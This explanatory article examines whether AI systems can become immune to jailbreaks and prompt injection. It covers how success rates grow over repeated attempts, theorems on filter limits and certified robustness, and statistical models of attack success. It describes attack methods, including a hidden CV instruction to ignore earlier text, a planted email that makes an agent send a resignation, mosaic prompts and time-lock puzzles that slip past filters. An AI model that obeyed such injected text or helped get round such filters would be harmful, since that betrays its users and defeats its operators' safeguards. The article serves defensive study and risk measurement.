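# Can AI systems become immune to adversarial attack? Attack success over repeated attempts, and how to limit the harm

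## Attacks, attempts and the two aims of defence

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Their developers train them to refuse certain requests. Companies also build them into agents, systems that read email, browse the web, write code and take actions for a person. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make such a system break its rules or serve the wrong person. Defenders want to make their systems immune to these attacks. If they cannot, they have to plan for attacks that succeed, and an attack that rarely works on a single attempt may well work for somebody who can try it a thousand times.

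### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to give help that its training or filters should make it refuse. Suppose developers have trained a school's AI homework tutor not to write pupils' essays. A pupil asks for a scene from a play in which a character reads a finished essay aloud, and the tutor writes the scene, including the essay. Other methods include translation into less common languages, persuasion, and automated search for strings of characters that weaken a refusal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods, including these three.

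Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. For example, a railway company might instruct its chatbot to discuss only trains, and a visitor could get it to write a limerick about cheese by claiming that the rule no longer applies. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text somewhere the model will read it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore everything earlier and approve the candidate for interview. The model gives the CV a high score, and the recruiter doesn't see the hidden line.

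Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people often use the term when they mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). His test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is that an attack counts as prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text to untrusted text. Direct injection is hard to distinguish from jailbreaking because the user is the attacker in both. In indirect injection, the user is usually the victim.

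### What the attacker can do

A threat model specifies what the attacker can see, change and try, and what counts as success. For jailbreaks, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) builds one from three parts: a criterion for which responses count as undesirable, a distribution of harmful requests from which testers draw their examples, and the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

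The success criterion alone can reverse a result. Nguyen and colleagues tried the translation attack on three models with 50 requests each. When they counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attack worked in 144 of 150 cases. When they had another model score whether each response answered the request specifically and convincingly, it worked in 4. They then read 50 responses from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing it or providing any help.

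The test conditions matter as much. A static attack set is a fixed collection of attacks that testers run against a model without adapting them to it. Such sets take little effort to use and make models easy to compare, but a model that resists every attack in the set may still fail against a new one. In the July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5 (the testing report that accompanies the release), Anthropic warns that static sets can give this false sense of security.

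An adaptive attacker knows or learns about the defence and revises the attack after each failure. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI describes training a language model to do this. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the target agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses that record to improve the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version.

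Outside attackers cannot read that reasoning, so a test of this kind can be harsher than real life. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own adaptive tests, whose threat model it describes as deliberately permissive. The attacker practises on the same scenarios used for scoring and gets many attempts at each, whereas real attackers seldom know the details of their target and risk detection each time they retry. But there can be many real attackers, and they have no deadline.

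Published results also depend on safeguards, the defences outside the model's own training. In some of its products, Anthropic uses probes to check incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, and a classifier to block dangerous actions. An attack on such a product has to get past the probes, the model and the classifier, so a success rate for the model alone does not measure how often attacks succeed against the whole product.

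### Immunity and a low success rate

A system is immune if no attack within a stated threat model succeeds, however many attempts the attacker makes. Immunity is always relative to the threat model. For example, a system could be immune to attackers who can only edit web pages but vulnerable to attackers who can send messages to its user's inbox.

A single confirmed success disproves a claim of immunity, but no number of failed attempts can establish one. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a tester who made 100 attempts would see no successes about 90% of the time. Establishing immunity therefore requires an argument about how the system works, for instance that the agent has no means of sending money, whatever anyone persuades it to attempt.

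A low attack success rate is a weaker property than immunity, and the difference shows over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. For an immune AI system, it would still be zero. They write that when a model refuses a request once and then complies on a later repetition, its training amounts to "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

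### Three ways to count successes

Imagine that testers try prompt injection on an email assistant in five scenarios, with ten attempts in each. The figures here are invented.

| Scenario | Successes in 10 attempts | Chance of success with 1 attempt | With 5 attempts | With 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a newsletter | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sort job applications | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
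| Book a meeting room | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Read a web page | 1 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Check a shared document | 4 | 40% | 97.6% | 100% |
| **All five** | **5 of 50** | **10%** | **29.5%** | **40%** |

The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, which here is 5 of 50, or 10%. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, which here is 2 of 5, or 40%. The attack success rate at k, or ASR@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the test cases. The bottom row shows ASR@k for three values of k. ASR@1 equals the attempt-level rate here because every scenario had the same number of attempts, and ASR@10 equals the scenario-level rate because the testers stopped at ten attempts.

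The values in between come from a formula that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 and that *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) applies to jailbreaks. For a scenario with n attempts and c successes, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. In the web page scenario there are 252 ways to choose five attempts out of ten, and 126 of them miss the one success, which leaves 50%. It is tempting to plug the observed 10% straight into the rule for independent attempts, which gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. That shortcut is biased, and its answers are too low on average.

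The formula treats attempts as interchangeable, but an adaptive attacker uses earlier attempts to plan later ones. A tester therefore has to check whether the first k attempts, in their original order, include a success.

The same test can therefore correctly be reported as a success rate of 10% or 40%. Neither figure shows that all the successful attacks came from two scenarios, or whether an eleventh attempt would have succeeded. The term "attack success rate" adds to the confusion because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, it usually refers to the share of the attacker's goals that succeed rather than the share of attacks. They found that Huang and colleagues had compared a rate of 89% for one jailbreak method with 31% for another, although the 89% was based on the best of 392 responses to each request and the 31% on a single response.

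### Preventing attacks and limiting the harm

Defenders can aim to prevent every attack from succeeding, or to limit what attackers gain and the damage they do when an attack succeeds. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) illustrates the second aim with a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules, expects that some customers will deceive the worker anyway, and has a separate system cap the refunds.

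Both aims fit in one formula:

expected loss = number of attack campaigns × probability that a campaign succeeds × damage per success

A campaign is everything one attacker does towards one goal, so its probability of success corresponds to ASR@k, where k is the number of attempts the attacker can make. An attacker can make many attempts with little effort because, as Anthropic notes, a single injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it.

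Prevention lowers the probability that a campaign succeeds. Immunity would reduce that probability to zero, and the other terms in the formula would then no longer matter. Cutting attempts short, for example by suspending a suspicious account, also lowers the probability, but it does not make the model itself harder to fool. Containment reduces the damage per success by designing the system so that a successful attack achieves little. Reducing attackers' gains lowers the number of campaigns, because people have less reason to attack when they gain less. An attacker's gain can differ from the damage done, since someone who deletes a company's files may earn nothing and still do great harm.

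A refund assistant might face 1,000 campaigns a year, each with a 2% chance of success and £5,000 of damage if it works. The expected loss would be £100,000. Better training that cut the chance of success to 0.2% would reduce the loss to £10,000. A £50 cap on refunds would reduce it to £1,000 without any improvement in the model, even with the chance of success still at 2%.

In practice, the factors affect one another, since a strong defence may make attackers give up or try harder. An average is also a poor guide where one success could be catastrophic. Containment is less useful against jailbreaks than against some other attacks. An operator can limit what a hijacked agent can do, but once a jailbroken model has given someone dangerous instructions, the harm happens outside any system the operator controls. Defence against jailbreaks therefore depends more on prevention and on making attempts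 take more effort or money.

### Is the flaw permanent?

In December 2025 two organisations said publicly that prevention would probably never be complete. One was the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. David C, its technical director for platforms research, whose CV example appears above, bases his argument on a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack on the databases behind websites. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A badly written website inserts whatever a visitor types into a form directly into such a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can read or change the whole database.

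Jeff Forristal documented the first such exploit in 1998, according to the security company Malwarebytes. Attacks peaked around 2010, and The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. They are now rare on websites because programmers can use parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database never interprets the text as a command, whatever it contains.

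David C argues that language models have no place for such a barrier. A model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's document as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to prioritise instructions, mark which passages are data, or scan for suspicious phrases, but he thinks these methods all try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He therefore calls the models "inherently confusable" and thinks defenders should aim to reduce the likelihood or the impact of attacks, the last two factors in the formula. The NCSC maintained this position in August 2026, when it advised organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

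He wrote that there is "a good chance" that developers will never properly mitigate prompt injection the way they did SQL injection. Some of the coverage was less careful, such as CyberScoop's headline *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection*, which presented this as certain.

OpenAI made its statement on 22 December 2025, while announcing a security update for the agent in its Atlas browser. Its automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections. In one demonstration, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a planted email, follows its instructions and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that it aimed to keep making attacks harder. The admission carries some weight because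 OpenAI has a browser agent to promote. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that automated attackers can catch obvious failures but "don't change the underlying dynamic".

These are expert judgements about models as developers build them now, and neither organisation offered a proof. The security writer Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026), where he wrote that prevention is known to be impossible in the general case, though developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader objected in the comments that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart.

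The release of Claude Opus 5 prompted Schneier's post. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Anthropic considered the model nearly immune in the company's own software, because no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser test scenarios with the strongest safeguards on. If the model is immune in the sense defined above, the warnings of December 2025 were too pessimistic for at least one product and one threat model. But attacks might still succeed at a low rate that the limited number of attempts failed to reveal.

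## What can be proved about immunity

Failed attacks cannot establish immunity, so a claim that a system is immune needs a proof. A claim that immunity is impossible also needs one, including Schneier's remark that prevention is impossible in the general case. Researchers have proved theorems on both sides. These do not contradict one another, because they make different assumptions about the attacker and the defence. How useful a theorem is depends on how well its assumptions match the systems people use.

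### Inputs near a boundary

Many of the early theorems concern image classifiers, programs that give each picture a label such as "ox" or "traffic light". An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, though a person would barely notice the change. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) investigated whether any classifier could avoid them.

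They treat a picture made of n numbers as a point in n-dimensional space, and a classifier as a way of dividing that space into regions, one per label. A point has an adversarial example if a region with a different label lies within a short distance ε of it. In their simplest theorem, the points lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. The theorem applies wherever the classifier draws its borders, to any label that covers no more than half of the sphere.

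The proof depends on how area behaves in many dimensions. On an ordinary globe, a strip from the equator to about 6 degrees north covers 10% of the northern hemisphere. In 1,000 dimensions, the same strip covers more than 99% of it, so almost every point in the hemisphere is a short step from the other side. A result called the isoperimetric inequality extends this to other shapes: if the other labels fill at least half of the sphere, the area within ε of them is smallest when they form an exact half-sphere. No cleverer border can do better. A random picture from the class is therefore either misclassified already or has an adversarial example, with probability at least

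1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

where V is the greatest density of the class's pictures, relative to an even spread over the sphere.

The strength of the bound depends mostly on V. If the pictures are spread evenly over half of the sphere, V is 2 and the globe calculation applies. If they are concentrated in a tiny patch, V can be so large that the bound drops below zero and guarantees nothing. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the same objection to geometric arguments in general, arguing that they explain nothing if natural pictures are in the middle of their region, far from any border.

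Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for pixel values between 0 and 1, and they show that a high number of dimensions does not by itself make classifiers easier to fool. Replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of identical pixels raises n, but the best possible classifier is no easier to fool once the size of the change is scaled to match. In their experiments, classifiers of small colour photographs (3,072 numbers each) were much easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged digits (3,136 numbers each). They attribute this mainly to the greater variety of the photographs. Because nobody knows the exact distribution of real images, they call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed". They also describe ways to avoid the theorem's limit. For instance, a classifier that can answer "I don't know" can leave gaps between the regions it assigns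 to different classes, although an attacker could still push pictures into the gaps.

For language models, the theorem is at most an analogy. A prompt is a sequence of separate tokens, and nobody has shown that harmful and harmless requests are spread across the space of prompts in the way the theorem requires.

### Drawing out rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about language models themselves. They describe a model as a mixture of two text generators, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

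P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved part before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small. The theorem assumes that α is above zero, that the bad part behaves badly after any prompt, and that the two parts stay distinguishable. This last condition means that each further sentence drawn from the bad part is, on average, more probable under P₋ than under P₊ by a factor of at least e^β. (The average is over logarithms.)

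The proof is an application of Bayes' rule. A prompt changes the weights of the two parts, because the model's next sentence depends on which of them was more likely to have produced the text so far. Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 5, the low end of the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. Each sentence of bad behaviour in the prompt then multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by about 148. After four sentences the odds are about 1 to 2, and after five they are about 70 to 1. In general, a prompt of

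(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad part's. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds fewer than one and a half sentences to the prompt in this example.

Some common defences also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs, but only a little. If the developer generates several answers and picks the best behaved, the required length grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. If the developer puts a fixed safety instruction at the start, the required length grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies strengthen the good part, so the attacker has to write more in total.

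Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2, a 2023 model. They could not extract its badly behaved part, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and prompted the original with sentences the copy generated. The original's behaviour approached the copy's after about three sentences.

The theorem is a serious objection to training that suppresses a behaviour without removing it, but it has limits. Real models may not divide into the two parts it assumes. It also measures behaviour one sentence at a time, and a model that produces one rude sentence is very different from one that produces pages of correct and dangerous instructions. The prompts in the proof are themselves samples of the bad behaviour. These are easy to write when the behaviour is rudeness, but someone who wants expert knowledge from a model may be unable to write expert samples. Finally, the theorem covers a model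 without filters, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect the model.

### Filters that must miss something

Developers can add filters that block harmful prompts or answers. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter that judges text by its meaning can do this perfectly. They start with programs, since models can write code, and apply Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem states that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

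Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever delete a file. If we added a line that deletes a file to the end of a program that otherwise deletes nothing, that line would run only if the original program finished. The checker could therefore determine whether any such program ever finishes running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

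Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it does not technically apply to real ones, as Glukhov and colleagues admit. It also does not rule out a filter that stops every harmful program but blocks some harmless ones. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) builds on this work to characterise when an output guard can be exact, and examines what is lost by blocking every doubtful output when some of those outputs may be needed for safety. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every mathematical truth, and concludes that no robust guardrail exists. These results are less discouraging than they sound, because people still find virus scanners useful even though Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a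 virus.

Glukhov and colleagues' next theorem does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can translate its answer into a code chosen by the user, that the user can decode it, and that the filter sees only the answer. The user can then choose a code that turns a forbidden answer into an allowed one, such as a weather report. A filter that has to forbid every disguised version of a forbidden answer must also forbid the weather report and, by the same reasoning, every other text. Such a filter must therefore allow everything or nothing.

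This conclusion depends heavily on the strict definition, under which a text is forbidden if anyone might have agreed to read it as code for something else. Glukhov and colleagues note that the theorem does not cover filters that receive the prompt along with the answer.

They then describe "mosaic prompts", which split a harmful request into harmless parts. A user might ask for each function of a malicious program in a separate conversation, then combine them. Each function has an innocent use, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time would detect nothing harmful. This seems the most practical of their arguments, because the user doesn't need to encode the request or find a flaw in the filter. But the user has to know how the parts fit together. At the extreme, somebody could assemble any text from single letters, but only if they already knew the text.

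*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that some prompts can get past any filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. Developers want fast filters because a filter as slow as the model makes each answer much more expensive. The proof hides a harmful instruction behind a time-lock puzzle, a problem that takes a set amount of computing time to solve, even with more computers.

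The puzzle is to find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, a product of two secret prime numbers. Someone who knows only n has to start with r and square t times in a row, taking the remainder each time, but someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow route takes ten squarings and ends at 16. A person who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can divide the exponent, 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and keep only the remainder, 4. Then 2⁴ gives the same answer, 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a far larger t.

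An attacker can therefore quickly make a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The attacker encrypts the harmful instruction with the solution as the key. To hide the puzzle and the encrypted instruction, the attacker uses a program that writes innocent prompts, using random numbers to choose each word. The attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted instruction, which look just as random, so the finished prompt reads like any other. The model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out.

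If time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe, then there are models that no fast filter can protect. The proof uses a model built to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. Ball and colleagues concede that this model may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, for example, a thief used a seemingly theoretical flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain to steal more than $60 million. The theorem does not show that an ordinary chatbot would decode such puzzles. It is most relevant when the model is untrusted, for instance because its maker may have planted a mechanism that does.

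A companion theorem covers filters on answers, including filters with more computing time than the model. It requires an equally artificial measure of harm, which counts an answer as harmful because of a message hidden in it. Ball and colleagues point out that a filter on answers is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorems also do not rule out defences with access to the model's internals, such as probes that read its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The researchers conclude that developers cannot leave safety entirely to outside filters, and that a model's judgment has to be part of the model.

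Some defences rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit for these "wrappers". It assumes that the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and that a small change in a prompt produces only a small change in the rewritten version. It also assumes that a continuous path connects any safe prompt to any unsafe one. Because the wrapper leaves every safe prompt on such a path unchanged and its output cannot change abruptly, it must also leave unchanged the prompt at the boundary, where the danger reaches the permitted limit. With a further assumption about how steeply the danger rises, a whole region of unsafe prompts remains unsafe after rewriting. The proof does not cover filters that refuse prompts, as many deployed systems do, because the switch from accepting to refusing is abrupt.

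### Guarantees against small changes

Some defences come with proofs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes one that rules out every successful attack up to a certain size. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to a classifier's training data, has no such proof, so a tester can only report that a particular attack failed.

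The method takes any image classifier, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, lets the classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of that label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change to the picture can alter the result if its size is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Size here means ordinary straight-line distance, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

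Suppose σ is 0.5, and 90% of noisy copies get the label "ox" while 10% get "traffic light". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is 0.64. A change of that size could alter 1,000 pixel values by about 5 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Any attack smaller than R fails, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy pictures, one around the original and one around the attacker's version. If the attacker moves the picture only slightly, the clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible classifier has a flat border at right angles to the attacker's move. Even with that classifier, the attacker must move the picture by 0.64 to reduce the vote for "ox" from 90% to 50%.

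This is immunity in the sense defined earlier, since the number of attempts makes no difference. The guarantee applies to one picture at a time, and it ensures that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct. The probabilities also have to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% risk of certifying too large a radius. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their 2019 system gave correct and certified labels for 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5, and for 12% at a radius of 3. More noise extends the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

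*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a method that offers a guarantee for prompts. Some jailbreaks add apparent gibberish to a forbidden request. Erase-and-check deletes up to d tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the method blocks the prompt.

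If the attacker added no more than d tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. A filter that recognises the plain request therefore catches every disguised version of this kind. The filter's accuracy on plain requests is a lower bound on its accuracy under attack, so testers can measure the protection without running attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, that figure was 92%. A small classifier trained for the job caught all 120 harmful test requests. When set to guard against endings of up to 20 tokens, Llama 2 correctly passed 97% of safe prompts and the classifier passed 98%.

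The computation required rises steeply if the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, because the method must then check every combination of deletions. A 15-token prompt has 9,949 versions with up to six tokens missing, and a 200-token prompt has more than 82 billion. Even on short prompts, the small classifier took 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens, compared with a hundredth of a second for one ordinary check.

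### Why rewording escapes the guarantees

Both guarantees cover every input within a certain distance of a known one. For pictures, small distances are a reasonable threat model if the attacker wants the change to go unnoticed. Someone attacking a chatbot doesn't need to keep the change small, because the altered prompt doesn't have to pass for the original. Kumar and colleagues make this point about gibberish, which people spot easily but which still works on models.

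The homework tutor, which must not write pupils' essays, should refuse "Write my essay" and accept "Mark my essay", though the two differ by only one word. "Could you draft 800 words on Macbeth for me to hand in?" asks for the same thing as "Write my essay" but shares no words with it. A radius around "Write my essay" wide enough to include the Macbeth request would also include a vast number of innocent requests. Erase-and-check offers no guarantee either, because no deletion turns the Macbeth request into "Write my essay". The filter might still recognise the Macbeth request, but the proof doesn't ensure that it will.

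Certifying a defence against free rewording would require a precise definition of "means the same thing" and a way to check all the texts that satisfy it. Nobody has either for ordinary language, so these certificates do not cover translation, persuasion or fictional framing.

### From existence to cost

Even if one of the impossibility theorems applies, so that some successful input exists, attackers may be unable to find it with the resources they can spare. Similarly, every online account has a password that opens it. If the password consists of 16 random keyboard characters, there are about 4 × 10³¹ possibilities. The account isn't immune, since an attacker with unlimited attempts would get in, but its owner has little reason to worry about someone guessing the password.

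Whether computational difficulty can protect a classifier depends on the problem. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proved that it cannot in one broad setting, where the n parts of an input vary independently and the size of an attack is the number of parts changed. In that setting, a reasonably fast algorithm can find an adversarial example by changing only about √n parts, without seeing inside the classifier. But the parts of real pictures and sentences are far from independent, and *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) argues that computational difficulty can protect a classifier in some problems.

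Computational difficulty can also hinder the defender. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) constructs a task for which a robust classifier exists, but a broad class of learning algorithms would need an exponential number of steps to find it. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) strengthened the result using a standard cryptographic assumption. Both tasks are artificial, and the first paper left open whether anything similar holds for natural data. If it does, developers could keep failing to build a robust system even though one is possible.

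The attacks in the language model proofs require very different resources. In Wolf and colleagues' proof, the attacker needs only a few sentences, but also needs a source of badly behaved text that resembles the model's own. Such a source is easier to get when the model's weights are public, since anyone can train a badly behaved copy. The attacker in Ball and colleagues' proof does very little computing but needs a model that will decode the message. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme attack that works even if a filter allows only two different answers. The user treats one as 0 and the other as 1, and extracts a forbidden text one bit per conversation. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 conversations, which an operator might well notice. None of these proofs gives the chance that an ordinary attacker, without such advantages, succeeds within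 k attempts.

Preventing attacks is also harder than the comparison with passwords suggests. Only one password opens an account, but many wordings of a forbidden request can succeed. A partial refusal can show an attacker what to change, whereas a wrong password reveals almost nothing about the right one. People can also share a wording that works.

Tests of filters are more encouraging than the theorems about them. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks against whole systems, with filters on both prompts and answers, and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every technique. They concluded that earlier tests of models without filters may have exaggerated the danger, but that filters could better balance catching attacks with avoiding false alarms. An attacker who adapts to the filters might do better, but the results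 suggest that the jailbreaks in circulation could usually be detected, unlike the prompts in Ball and colleagues' proof.

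## The mathematics of repeated attempts

Even if we know that a successful attack exists, the number of attempts needed to find one depends on how the chance of success varies between targets and from one attempt to the next. A defender also needs to know how it varies to predict the success rate over thousands of attempts from a rate measured over a few. A target is one thing the attacker tries to break, such as a forbidden request in a jailbreak test or a scenario in a prompt injection test.

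### The same chance every time

Suppose each attempt on a target succeeds with probability p, however the earlier attempts went. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and k in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker succeeds unless all k attempts fail, so

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1%, as in the earlier example from Nguyen and colleagues, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400.

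When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), so the attacker's chance of success depends almost entirely on the product of p and k. That chance reaches 50% after about 0.7/p attempts and 95% after about 3/p. If a defence makes each attempt ten times less likely to work, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That might stop a person typing by hand, but it may make little difference to an attacker using a program.

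### When targets differ in difficulty

Real targets vary in difficulty, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that putting the average p into the formula generally gives the wrong average result. Suppose a test has 100 requests, of which ten have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other 90 never succeed. The average p is 1%, so the formula predicts 98% success after 400 attempts at each request, but the true figure is 10%.

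Less extreme mixtures produce smaller errors in the same direction. The failure probability (1 − p)^k falls steeply as p rises from zero and then flattens out, so a few hard targets raise the average failure rate more than a few easy ones lower it. Pooling targets that differ therefore gives answers that are too high. The shortcut in the earlier email assistant example gave answers that were too low, because the testers had only a noisy estimate of p for a single scenario.

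These differences solve a puzzle in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* The paper examines repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests and repeated attempts by language models at 128 mathematics problems. On each separate target, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula requires. Averaged over targets, however, it usually fell as a power law, roughly

average failure ≈ C × k^(−a),

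where C and a are constants. (Strictly, the power law describes the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost equal to the failure rate once most attacks succeed.) In an exponential decline, each extra attempt multiplies the failure rate by the same factor. In a power law, it takes a tenfold increase in attempts to do that, so progress becomes slower and slower.

A hypothetical mix of targets shows how one pattern produces the other. Half of the targets have a p of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on, with each group half as large as the one before and its p a tenth as high.

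| Attempts on each target | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 94.7% | 64.9% | 32.9% | 16.5% | 8.2% |

From ten attempts onwards, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the average failure rate, which is a power law with a = 0.30. After k attempts, the attacker has almost certainly broken the targets with p far above 1/k and almost certainly failed on those with p far below it, so the average failure rate is roughly the share of targets with p below 1/k. In this mixture, that share halves whenever k grows tenfold.

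The paper proves the general rule. If the density of targets near p = 0 behaves like c × p^(a−1), the average failure rate approaches

c × Γ(a) × k^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The calculation replaces (1 − p)^k with e^(−pk) and averages it over that density. The paper also proves the converse under mild conditions, so a lasting power law requires this kind of supply of very hard targets.

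Without that supply, the power law disappears. Attackers broke Meta's Llama 3 8B on every request within the permitted number of attempts, and the attacks' average failure rate fell faster than any power law. The paper suggests that the supply is so common because benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and because researchers take more interest in results that form a neat pattern. If so, the exponent a depends partly on which requests were chosen for testing, and an attacker with other goals could face a different curve.

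### The Beta model

To forecast success at a number of attempts nobody has tried, a tester needs a specific distribution for p. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta distribution in a method they call SABER. It describes quantities between 0 and 1, and its density is

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b).

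Here a and b are positive numbers that set the distribution's shape. The constant B(a, b) makes the total probability equal 1, and it equals the integral of p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) from 0 to 1.

The average failure rate after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent of 1 − p from b − 1 to b + k − 1. The integral is then B(a, b + k), and so

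average failure = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b).

For large k, the failure rate approaches Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) × k^(−a), a power law whose exponent is set by the Beta distribution's parameter a. The failure rate falls faster when a is larger. Feng and colleagues find that a is often below 1 for common jailbreak methods, so the density is highest near p = 0.

The same result can be written as a chain of single attempts. If an attacker has already failed j times on a target, the chance that the next attempt works is

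a / (a + b + j).

This declines with every failure, even though each target's p stays the same, because the easy targets are broken early. A target that has survived 100 attempts is probably a hard one.

To fit the model, a tester makes n attempts on each target, counts the successes, and finds the a and b that make those counts most likely. Feng and colleagues then usually start from the measured ASR@n and use the fitted a only to extend it:

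ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^a.

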